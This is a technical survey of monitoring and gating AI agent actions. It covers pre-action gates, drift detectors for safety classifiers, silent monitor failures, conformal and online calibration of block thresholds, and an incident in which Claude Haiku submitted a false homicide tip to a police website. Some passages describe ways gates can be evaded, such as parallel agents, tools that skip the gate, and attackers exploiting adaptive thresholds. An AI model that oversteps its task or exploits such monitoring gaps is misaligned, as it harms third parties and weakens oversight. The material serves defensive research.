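Even with a correct rule, a monitor can prevent an action only if it checks the action before it happens. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes software that holds an action until a monitor allows or blocks it from software that only reports the action. A monitor that receives a report of an email after it is sent can alert someone but cannot stop the email.

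Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

- Every action that can have an effect passes through the gate.
- The gate checks each action against an up-to-date record of completed actions, one at a time.
- It rejects every action that would violate the policy.
- A rejection really stops the action, and so does a failure of the monitor.

The second condition is easy to break when agents work in parallel. Suppose two agents each propose a $6,000 transfer to the same supplier under the $10,000 limit. If the gate checks both transfers before recording either, it adds each one to a previous total of zero and allows $12,000. The first condition fails if an agent can reach the payment system through a tool that isn't connected to the gate.

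The record must also contain the right evidence. Ferrando points out that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval. The record must also distinguish attempts from completed actions. If a rule forbids the assistant from ever attempting an unapproved payment, one blocked attempt breaks the rule permanently. A gate that blocks payments whenever the rule is broken would then block every later payment, including approved ones.

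### Detecting drift

A classifier can become less accurate without producing any error message, and the labels that would reveal this may take weeks to arrive. A drift detector needs no labels because it looks for a change in the classifier's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) evaluates this approach with a sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

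The test compares the most recent scores with a fixed reference set. For each possible score x, it calculates the share of recent cases that score x or less, and the same share for the reference cases. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Suppose 90% of the office assistant's reference actions scored 0.2 or less, but only 60% of its latest 100 actions did. The gap at 0.2 is 0.30, so D is at least 0.30. Each new action replaces the oldest one in the window, and the detector recalculates D. It raises an alarm when D passes a threshold. Leong set the threshold by running 50 streams without a shift, recording the largest D in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those values. In one experiment the threshold was 0.292, so the assistant's gap of 0.30 would have set off an alarm.

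The main experiment had 800 cells, one for each combination of four safety classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes (100 and 200 scores) and 20 random seeds. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 shifted ones. The shifted prompts were of five kinds: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, harmful passages placed in long harmless texts, prompts from public jailbreak collections, and harmful prompts with machine-generated endings. Leong counted an alarm as a detection only if it came after the switch and a matching stream without a shift raised none.

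By that standard, the detector succeeded in 694 cells, or 86.8%. It never missed a shift altogether. In the other 106 cells, it raised an alarm too early, on the matching stream, or both. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the switch, or about six minutes at the office assistant's pace of 10,000 actions a day. The average ranged from about 24 prompts for one classifier on the jailbreak collections to 94 for another on Singlish.

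These figures are for an abrupt change, after which every prompt is of the new kind. In a separate simulation, Leong mixed shifted cases into ordinary traffic at a constant rate. The same test detected at least 80% of the shifts only once these cases made up 20% of the traffic. If the office assistant's violations doubled from 1% to 2% of its proposals, the test would probably not detect it. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected shifts at 4% of traffic, but only after about 930 cases.

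The experiment measures how well the detector finds constructed shifts in scores, not whether it detects lost accuracy. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so a classifier that correctly scored the harmful ones higher would cause an alarm. Some alarms came from harmless text. Leong's software cut each prompt to 1,000 characters, which left only the harmless surrounding material in 200 of the 300 long texts.

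A classifier can also lose accuracy while its scores stay the same. When the company bans sharing customer lists with a contractor, the emails and their scores may not change, so a detector that uses only scores would miss the loss of accuracy.

False alarms are also a problem when ordinary traffic is varied. Leong tested one classifier on a mixture of harmless prompts that included general questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, largely because of the creative writing. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample brought the rate down to 2.6%. A company therefore needs to calibrate the detector on its own traffic and recalibrate it when the assistant takes on a new kind of work. Even a correct alarm does not repair the classifier, and the reweighting method Leong tried as a repair often failed.

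### When the monitor returns nothing

Monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. Leong had three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) each score 100 prompts for risk, with a limit of 16 tokens per reply. None returned any valid scores. The models had spent all their tokens on hidden reasoning, so the visible replies were empty. With a limit of 500 tokens, each model returned valid scores for at least 99 of the 100 prompts and separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

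The danger depends on how the surrounding software handles an empty reply. In an earlier trial, Leong's software scored empty replies as 1.0, the highest risk score. Largely for this reason, 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every input as dangerous. That mistake is easy to spot because a gate using those scores would block everything. If the software had treated empty replies as safe, every harmful prompt would have passed and the gate would have appeared to work normally.

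Testing on ordinary traffic may not reveal the problem. About half of o3's replies to harmless prompts were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with machine-generated endings needed a limit of 117 to reach the same rate. At a limit of 80, o3 would score nearly all the harmless prompts, but it returned a valid score for only 13% of the harmful ones. A company that tested this monitor at that limit on harmless emails would conclude that it worked. The harmful prompts also differed in length and style, so harmfulness may not be the cause of the difference.

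Leong recommends counting an empty reply as a failure of the monitor. A gate can then block the action until it gets a valid score, as Ferrando's fourth condition requires. This stops the assistant whenever the monitor breaks down, which is inconvenient but makes the breakdown hard to overlook.

### Eighty-one days

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

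Part of that delay may have come after Anthropic found the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model submitted it. The incident partly supports monitoring, because few people would have thought to write a rule against false murder tips, and Anthropic did eventually find this one. But the spam label did more to limit the harm than Anthropic's monitoring, which came too late to stop a detective from acting on the tip.

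An informal monitor has no bound on detection time, such as a guarantee that at least 95% of harmful actions will be found within seven days. Without a bound, nobody can say whether 81 days was typical or an unlucky exception, or how many similar actions remain undiscovered. A long delay also matters more in a busy system. If the company took 81 days to discover that its gate was missing five violations a day, the office assistant would have released about 405 violations by then.

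Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That prevents such incidents no matter how slow the monitoring is, but the company cannot cut off that access for an assistant that has to send emails and make payments.

It can, however, choose which actions its auditors read at random. If they read 500 of the 9,865 actions released each day, any one violation has about a 5% chance of being read, so a single false tip would probably be missed. But if a fault causes one violation every day, the auditors have a 95% chance of reading at least one within 58 days. This bounds the detection time, provided that the auditors recognise a violation when they read it. Reading 2,000 actions a day would reduce the 58 days to 14.

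## The case for calibrating error rates with conformal prediction

A company can also use its auditors' labels to set the gate's threshold so that the miss rate has a stated bound. Conformal prediction provides this bound without requiring a model of the world, which a proof about an office assistant would need.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend the method for black-box models in high-risk settings such as medical diagnosis. It works even if the model is inaccurate, and it does not assume that the data follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. The guarantee also holds for a limited number of cases, whereas many statistical results hold only as that number approaches infinity. Their opening example needs about 500 labelled cases and a few lines of code.

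### From ranks to a guarantee

The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses calibration cases that played no part in training the model. Suppose the office assistant sorts incoming mail by department and may return several candidates. The company allows an error rate of α and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a department fits a letter. One minus the probability that the model gives the department will do.
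2. Calculate the score of the correct department for each of n labelled letters.
3. Find the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new letter, return every department whose score is no higher than that.

The new letter's correct department is still unknown, but it also has a score. If the old and new letters are exchangeable and no scores tie, that score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The returned set contains the correct department exactly when the rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). Because k is rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1).

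Only violations affect the gate's miss rate, so the company calibrates on violations alone. A violation that looks harmless is atypical, so a low suspicion score means a high nonconformity score. With 999 labelled violations instead of the earlier 99, and the same 5% target, k is 950. The violation with the 950th smallest nonconformity score has the 50th lowest suspicion score. The gate blocks everything at or above that suspicion score and again misses a new violation with probability 5%.

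If the screening model's scores were random, the gate would still miss only 5% of violations, but it would have to block about 95% of all actions to do so.

### The miss rate of one particular gate

This 5% is again an average over calibration sets, and the company has only one. Replacing each suspicion score with the share of all possible violations that score lower shows how much the miss rate varies between sets. If the violations are independent draws, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The gate's true miss rate is the 50th lowest of the 999 shares, which follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution.

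This distribution has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets lead to a true miss rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. For the office assistant, that means roughly 1,400 to 2,300 released violations a year. Nearly half of calibration sets lead to a miss rate above 5%.

An expected-risk bound like this one suits a vendor that calibrates gates for thousands of customers and cares about the average miss rate. A company with a single gate may prefer a high-probability bound, which limits the chance that its own gate has a high miss rate. To get that bound, the company can block everything at or above the 39th lowest score instead of the 50th. Fewer than 5% of calibration sets would then produce a gate with a true miss rate above 5%, but the stricter threshold also blocks more harmless actions.

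### Errors that vary in size

Some errors are worse than others. Suppose the assistant removes personal details from outgoing emails, and the loss for each email is the share of personal details left in. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to losses like this. Let λ measure how strict the system is, let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i, and let B be the largest possible loss. Their rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

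[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration emails, a maximum loss of 1 and a 5% target, the losses can add up to at most 49. That could mean 49 emails with every detail left in, or 490 emails each with a tenth of the details left in.

The proof starts with a hypothetical case in which the company already knows the new email's losses and chooses the smallest λ that keeps the average over all 1,000 emails within 5%. This choice doesn't depend on which email is new, so by exchangeability the new email's expected loss is at most 5%. The company doesn't actually know the new loss, so it uses the worst possible value, B, instead. The resulting λ is at least as strict as the hypothetical one, and a stricter setting never increases the loss, so the 5% bound still holds.

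When each loss is either 0 or 1, the rule is the same as split conformal prediction. For the gate, it allows 49 misses among the 999 old violations, which again puts the threshold at the 50th lowest score.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels. They randomly split the images 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits.

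The rule needs a loss that never rises as the system becomes stricter, and the release error rate can break this condition. If a stricter gate blocks 1,000 more harmless actions but no more violations, the release error rate rises from 5 in 9,865 to 5 in 8,865. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the expected loss can be almost as high as B, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the condition by splitting the proof into two steps. Losses that meet the condition make the choice of λ stable, meaning roughly that leaving out one case cannot lead to a riskier choice, and this stability is enough to control the risk. The approach can therefore extend to other losses if the algorithm is stable.

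### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a method that gives a high-probability bound on risk and works for losses that can rise and fall as the threshold changes. The company lists candidate thresholds and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its true risk is above α. It keeps the thresholds for which the data reject that hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold it keeps has a risk of at most α.

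*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple p-value for these tests, based on Hoeffding's inequality. If the observed risk R̂ on m calibration cases is below α, then

p = exp(−2m(α − R̂)²)

A threshold that misses 11 of the 999 old violations has a p-value of 0.048, so it passes at the 5% level. One that misses 12 has a p-value of 0.056 and fails. The inequality allows for any loss between 0 and 1, which makes it very cautious for simple counts of misses. An exact binomial test allows far more misses:

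| Method | What it guarantees | Misses allowed among 999 old violations |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Miss rate of 5% on average over calibration sets | 49 |
| Exact binomial test | Miss rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence | 38 |
| Hoeffding test | Miss rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence | 11 |

Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. With 100 thresholds, the simplest correction is to require a p-value below 0.0005 for each. But under the Hoeffding test, even a threshold that misses none of the 999 violations has a p-value of 0.007, so no threshold would pass. A better approach is to start with the strictest threshold, test progressively looser ones and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5% level, because the company makes a mistake only if the first bad threshold it tests passes.

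### Calibrated gates for language models

Feng and colleagues developed CORA, a gate for phone agents that applies conformal risk control to individual taps, swipes and typed inputs. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed action, given the current screen and the user's original goal. If the score is above the calibrated threshold, another model decides whether to abort, ask the user or have the agent reconsider.

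With a 5% limit and 1,075 held-out cases for calibration, the method chose a threshold of 0.952. The agent carried out 90% of the proposed actions, and 2.42% of all proposed actions were both harmful and executed. This rate is surprisingly far below the limit. In theory, if the scores are continuous and the calibration and evaluation data come from the same distribution, the expected rate is within 0.2 percentage points of 5%. Many scores may have been tied, or the calibration data may have been riskier than the evaluation data.

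Feng and colleagues also ran CORA on 150 harmful tasks that people had written separately from the calibration data, so the theorem does not apply. Harmful executed actions made up 4.37% of all steps for CORA and 3.58% for AutoGLM, an agent without the gate. CORA's "goal achievement rate" was 80% and AutoGLM's was 44%, but the paper's appendix defines this as the share of steps executed, so it does not show that CORA completed more tasks. On another benchmark, CORA caught 76% of unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 54% of safe ones.

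Kotte (2026) asks in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* when calibration can succeed. The systems in this study release a language model's answer only if its reliability score is high enough, to keep the error rate among released answers below α.

Suppose the model is wrong on a share μ of all questions and the system releases a share p of its answers. The released answers can contribute at most αp to the total error, and the withheld ones at most 1 − p. So μ is at most αp + 1 − p, which means that

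share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

This limit applies to every method, however much calibration data it has. When a model with 72 billion parameters extracted names from news articles, its average error was 24%. To reach a 10% error target, a system would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs. For the office assistant, 1% of proposals are violations, so lowering the release error rate to 0.05% means blocking at least 95 of the 10,000 daily actions, and the example gate blocks 135.

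Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, reliability score and target, using six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A Hoeffding bound certified 51 of them at 90% confidence. A bound that uses the variance of the errors certified 72, and one based on betting certified 80. None of the certified systems exceeded its target on the test data. In most of the uncertified combinations, the model made too many errors or the score did not separate good answers from bad ones well enough.

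### Certificates that block everything

A gate that blocks every action never misses a violation, so it satisfies any bound on the miss rate. When Ray calibrated gates for the 23 judges described earlier with a 5% target, every gate had to block every action.

However, that result reflects the sample size more than the judges. Ray had 35 attackers' goals and used half of them, 17 or 18, for calibration. Even if a gate misses none of 18 violations, the conformal formula gives (0 + 1)/19, or 5.3%, which is above the target. No gate can meet a 5% target this way with fewer than 19 labelled violations. The results for a 10% target are more informative. One of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of ordinary requests.

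Useful text can disappear in the same way. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) studied filters that remove doubtful claims from a model's answer until the rest is probably free of errors. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee allowed almost all of it to stay.

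Jessica Hullman writes in a statistics blog post, *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, that conformal prediction at first seemed almost too good to be true. She found it odd that its advocates were so enthusiastic when its usefulness depends so heavily on the choice of score.

Advocates accept that dependence. Angelopoulos and Bates note that random scores produce valid but useless prediction sets. Replying to Hullman's post, Angelopoulos suggested treating conformal prediction as an "insurance policy" on top of a good measure of uncertainty. Better scores allow more claims to be kept under the same guarantee. By training a combination of four scores, Cherian and colleagues raised the average share of claims kept under a 90% guarantee from 24% to 39%. They also developed a way to lower the stated confidence for difficult questions, so that users get a fuller answer with a weaker but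 valid guarantee.

A vacuous certificate is also easy to detect if the vendor has to report what fraction of harmless actions the gate blocks. Ray recommends reporting that rate alongside the miss rate.

### What an average can hide

In the same discussion, Angelopoulos stressed that all the errors could fall on one class of cases. Cherian and colleagues warn that a language model's results may be systematically worse on the most safety-critical prompts. In their experiments, filtered answers were correct less often when the subject was probably rare in the model's training data.

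Exact guarantees for every individual input are impossible without further assumptions, as Barber, Candès and colleagues explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), Vovk and colleagues showed in 2005 that when inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must return trivial prediction sets.

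The company has probably never seen an email exactly like the next one, so it cannot use its data to rule out that every such email is a violation, whatever its suspicion score. To guarantee a 5% miss rate under all possible distributions, the gate would have to block that email at least 95% of the time. The same is true of every other new email, including the harmless ones.

Researchers therefore aim for guarantees over groups chosen in advance, such as medical topics or types of action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* sets a separate threshold for each role that a field can have in a tool call. In a payment, for example, the account is a "target" and the message is "content". If a role makes up a share p of all fields, a limit of α on the average error rate across fields still allows an error rate of up to α/p in that role. In the study's data, about 12% of fields were targets, so a 1% limit on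 the average could allow errors in about 8% of targets.

The researchers tested this on recorded runs of six language models under attack. On one benchmark, a single threshold with a 10% budget kept the overall violation rate to 2.9% but let through every target field that an attacker had changed. With separate thresholds and a 1% budget, the average violation rate for target fields was at most 0.3% for any model.

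Separate thresholds reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 35% without any defence to 10% if the system rejected suspicious calls, or 25% if it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones. Some groups were also too small to support strict error budgets. No calibration set had more than 22 credential fields, and 22 fields cannot support a budget below 1/23, or 4.3%. The researchers combined credentials with other high-risk roles to certify the group at 1%, but the rate for credentials alone could again be higher than that average.

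The same trade-off would apply to the office assistant. If 99 of its 999 labelled violations were payments, a separate 5% threshold for payments would be calibrated on those 99 cases alone. The true miss rate for payments could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7% to 10%.

### Reweighting after a shift

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If they differ only slightly, so that no event's probability changes by more than 2 percentage points, the expected miss rate can rise by at most 2 points, from 5% to 7%. But a company rarely knows how large the difference is.

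Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a correction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). It applies when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to how common such inputs are now, divided by how common they were during calibration:

w(x) = new probability of x / old probability of x

Suppose the 999 old violations consist of 900 emails and 99 payments, and that at the end of the month payments rise from 10% of violations to 30%. Each old payment then gets a weight of 3, and each old email a weight of about 0.78. A new payment also has a weight of 3, which brings the total to 1,000. With a 5% target, the missed violations can have a total weight of at most 50. The method counts the new payment as a miss, to be safe, which leaves 47 for the old violations that the gate misses. Each missed payment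 uses up almost four times as much of that 47 as a missed email.

Reweighting makes the result depend heavily on a few cases. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example it is about 690 instead of 999, so the miss rate will vary more from one calibration set to another.

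The correction also requires knowing the weights. In practice, companies have to estimate them, usually by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Leong tried this on four safety classifiers and found that it failed for three: Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Text-Moderation.

The estimate used the classifiers' internal representations, which have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and there were only 300 calibration cases. With so many dimensions, the estimator could separate old cases from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old case the lowest weight allowed, 0.1. Because these weights were all equal, the reweighting had almost no effect. The effective sample size did not reveal the failure, because it was about 300 out of 300, which normally suggests that little has changed.

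Reweighting worked better for the fourth classifier, DeBERTa. When the traffic switched to paraphrased harmful prompts, it raised DeBERTa's coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%, against a target of 90%. On prompts with machine-generated endings designed to fool DeBERTa, it raised coverage by only 2 percentage points.

Leong then used principal component analysis to reduce the representations to 32 dimensions. On prompts from public jailbreak collections, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, the weights for ShieldGemma collapsed again, and with 128 they collapsed for both models. Leong did not test the repair on the other kinds of shift.

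These gains are not guaranteed, because the theory assumes that only the inputs change. Here the labels changed too, since the calibration cases were all harmless and the new ones all harmful. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets. Some of the extra coverage may have come from answering "harmless or harmful", which is always correct but gives a gate no basis for a decision.

Even correct weights cannot compensate for a model that has become too inaccurate. Kotte calibrated 16 systems on one dataset and used them on another, where the models were wrong 40% to 84% of the time. Of these systems, 14 exceeded the 10% error target. To meet the target at those error rates, any method would have to withhold at least a third of the answers.

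The most reliable remedy is to recalibrate on labelled cases from the new conditions, which restores the original guarantee. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* includes a test in which the detector could no longer match attackers' text word for word. A threshold set before this change let through violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibration reduced the average to 0.04%, but the system then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields because its scores had become nearly useless. Recalibration also requires new labels, which online methods use one at a time as they arrive.

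## Online conformal bounds that adjust as data arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, recalibrates a little after every new label. The company keeps its target error rate, α, but sets the gate's threshold with a working level, α(t), that changes from round to round:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

For the office assistant, a round is one labelled violation, whether the gate released it or blocked it. In each round, err(t) is 1 if the gate missed the violation and 0 if it caught it, and γ is the step size. The working level replaces the fixed 5% used in split conformal prediction. With 999 old violations and a working level of 4%, the gate blocks everything that scores at or above the 40th lowest old suspicion score, rather than the 50th lowest as it would at 5%.

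With a 5% target and a step size of 0.005, each catch raises the working level by 0.025 percentage points and each miss lowers it by 0.475. One miss therefore cancels nineteen catches, which is the ratio that a 5% miss rate requires. Suppose the gate starts at 5% and misses the third of its first five violations:

| Round | Working level | Gate blocks from | Outcome | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
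| 1 | 5.000% | 50th lowest old score | Caught | +0.025 |
| 2 | 5.025% | 50th | Caught | +0.025 |
| 3 | 5.050% | 50th | Missed | −0.475 |
| 4 | 4.575% | 45th | Caught | +0.025 |
| 5 | 4.600% | 46th | Caught | +0.025 |

The sixth round starts at 4.625%. The gate is now stricter than at the start, because one miss in five is well above the target.

### Why the long-run rate comes out right

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the working level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Below 0, the gate blocks everything, so it cannot miss and the level must rise. Above 1, the gate releases everything, so every violation is a miss and the level must fall. Since each update changes the level by less than γ, the level never goes more than γ below 0 or above 1.

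The second step adds up all the changes. If the gate misses M violations in T rounds, the intermediate levels cancel (mathematicians call such a sum telescoping), which leaves

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(Tα − M)

Rearranging this gives

M/T − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

The left side is the gap between the observed miss rate and the target. On the right side, the final level differs from the starting level by at most max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ, by the first step. Dividing that by γT gives the bound.

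This argument doesn't use probability, so it holds even if the violations depend on one another, change without warning or come from an attacker who knows every threshold.

One of the argument's two requirements is that the company learns err(t) in every round, because the update uses it. But labels often arrive late or not at all, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) is one of several attempts to work with less feedback.

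The gate must also be allowed to block every email. If the company required that the least suspicious half of emails always go out, an attacker could put every violation in that half. The working level would keep falling below zero, but the gate would keep missing violations.

### How approximate the bound is

With these settings, the bound is 191/T, as given earlier. The observed miss rate is certain to be within 19.1 percentage points of 5% after 1,000 labelled violations, and within 1.9 points after 10,000. At 100 violations a day, reaching those counts takes 10 and 100 days.

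Most of that gap covers miss rates below the target, which are safe. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) gives separate limits for too many errors and too few. The miss rate can exceed the target only if the working level ends up below its starting point of 5%, and it has little room to fall from there. The number of misses above the target is therefore at most (0.05 + 0.005)/0.005, or 11, however long the gate runs. The miss rate is at most 6.1% after 1,000 violations and 5.11% after 10,000.

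The one-sided limit allows only 46 misses in the first week, whereas the symmetric bound allowed 226. Contrary to the earlier conclusion, a first week with 70 misses would therefore mean that the software has a fault or that labels are missing.

The limit of 11 applies only if counting starts when the gate does. A run of caught violations raises the working level, after which the gate can miss many in a row. Suppose the old scores stay fixed and an attacker submits only blatant violations for 38 days. The gate catches all 3,800, and its working level climbs from 5% to 100%. If the attacker then switches to violations that look harmless, the gate will miss about 210 in a row, or two days' worth, before it blocks everything. The miss rate since the start would still be only about 5.3%.

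A larger step size shortens such stretches and tightens the bound. At γ = 0.05 the bound is 20/T, or 2 percentage points after 1,000 violations. But at that step size, one miss would lower the working level from 5% to 0.25%, and the gate would block far more harmless actions until it had caught about nineteen more violations. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting it adapt. In their theory, larger steps work better when the ideal level moves faster, but a company rarely knows how fast that is.

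Gibbs and Candès argue that a better proof could not give a smaller bound without an assumption about the starting level. If the ideal level is far from the start, the method needs time to reach it, and errors accumulate along the way.

### Stock volatility and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices. They used a standard financial model to predict each stock's volatility, measured as the square of its daily return, from the previous 1,250 trading days. The method then put a range around each prediction, with a target of 90% coverage. For comparison, they also ran a version that kept the working level fixed at 10%.

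They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them. During the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the fixed version's coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell well below 90%. The adaptive version's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would have if each day had an independent 10% chance of an error. They report that the adaptive version performed well on all 12 stocks.

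These results are averages over 500 trading days, or about two years. Ten errors in a row would move the average by only two percentage points, so the results don't rule out some two-week periods with many errors.

The choice of score also affected coverage. In the main experiment, the score was each prediction error divided by the predicted volatility. Without that division, typical scores rose and fell with the market, and even the adaptive version's coverage swung much further from 90%.

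In a second experiment, Gibbs and Candès predicted Joe Biden's vote in about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate the order in which results arrive. The fixed version's coverage dropped each time the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive version's stayed near 90%.

### A gate that ignores the actions

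The main objection is that a useless method can meet the same bound. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a strategy that returns every possible answer on 95% of rounds and no answer on the rest. It achieves 95% coverage without using the data. The equivalent gate resembles the one described earlier, which blocks everything on 95% of rounds and releases everything on the rest.

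If this gate switches based on the round number, its number of misses is always within one of the target. Its bound is therefore about 1/T, compared with 191/T for adaptive conformal inference, so by this measure the useless gate is about 200 times better.

Unlike this strategy, adaptive conformal inference uses the data, and it gets far better results on stocks than the strategy could. But the long-run bound does not explain those results. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) acknowledge the concern that their first method might reach the right average by alternating between levels that are too strict and too loose.

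Bastani and colleagues fix this by requiring the right miss rate at each threshold separately. Among all the rounds in which the gate used a particular threshold, it must miss about 5% of violations. The useless gate fails this test because it misses 0% of violations when it blocks everything and 100% when it blocks nothing. The same guarantee applies within groups that the company names in advance, such as payments and late-night actions, even if the groups overlap.

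This method also works for any sequence of data, but it needs many labels. If the gate has used a threshold n times for a group, the permitted gap is roughly 1/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 bad payments a day, the gap for payments would take 100 days to shrink to about 3 points, even if the gate used one threshold throughout. In simulations by Gibbs and Candès, the method did slightly better than theirs on stable data but adapted poorly when the data shifted.

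### Bounds over shorter intervals

Other researchers use regret, a measure from online learning, to rule out useless strategies. The loss in each round depends on β(t), the highest working level at which the gate would still have caught violation t. If the actual level was lower than β(t), the gate caught the violation but was stricter than necessary, and the loss is 0.05 times the difference. If the actual level was higher, the gate missed the violation, and the loss is 0.95 times the difference. Regret is the total loss minus the total for the best single level, chosen in hindsight.

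Adaptive conformal inference updates the level with a gradient step on this loss, which moves the level in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. If new violations resemble the old ones, β(t) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A gate that stays at 5% then has an average loss of about 0.024 per round. The gate that ignores the actions averages about 0.048, so its regret keeps growing by about 0.024 per round. A good method's regret grows more and more slowly, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

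A method can have low regret over a year and still perform badly for a week. To address this, Gibbs and Candès, in their 2023 paper, run eight copies of the original method in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. The final level is a weighted average of the copies' levels, with more weight on copies that have done well recently. After a sudden shift, the copies with large steps soon get most of the weight.

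This gives a regret bound for every interval of a length the company chooses. Gibbs and Candès tuned the method for 500 rounds, which would be five days for the office gate. The bound needs no assumptions about the data, but interpreting it as a statement about the miss rate requires two. The distribution of scores must be smooth enough that a small change in the level changes the miss rate only slightly, and the ideal level must not move too much within the interval.

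Even then, the bound tightens slowly. If the ideal level stays fixed, the time interval must be about 16 times longer to halve the permitted distance from that level. The new method also loses the exact long-run guarantee unless it gradually stops favouring recent data. In practice, its long-run error rate can be slightly off target, although Gibbs and Candès found the difference too small to matter in their examples.

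Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, remove the need to choose an interval length. Their algorithm starts a new copy in every round and gives each copy a limited lifetime. Some copies last only a few rounds and others thousands, so at any time there are copies trained only on recent data. For every interval of k rounds in a stream of T, the regret is at most

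15D√(k(log T + 1))

where D is the largest possible score. This formula is of little use for short intervals. Over a year of 36,500 violations, the limit for one week is about 1,350D. Yet even if the gate made the worst possible error on all 700 of that week's violations, its total loss would be only 665D. The limit rules out nothing for intervals shorter than about 29 days.

The algorithm performs much better than its bound. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested it on thousands of time series, with a target of 90% coverage, and recorded how far coverage was from the target in the worst 20 consecutive steps. On 4,227 daily series, with a forecasting model called Prophet, this worst gap averaged 61 percentage points for split conformal prediction, 40 for an earlier version of Gibbs and Candès's parallel method, and 17 for the new algorithm. Even an ideal method would have a worst gap of more than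 10 points by chance, so there was little room left for improvement.

As with the parallel method, a guarantee about coverage in every interval requires further assumptions about the distribution of scores. Without them, Bhatnagar and colleagues prove only that coverage approaches the target in the long run, and more slowly than with the original method.

### Controlling other losses online

The same update can control losses other than misses. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) replaces err(t) with any loss that has a fixed upper limit, such as the share of personal details left in an outgoing email. When an email's loss exceeds the target, the system becomes stricter, and the larger the share left in, the larger the adjustment.

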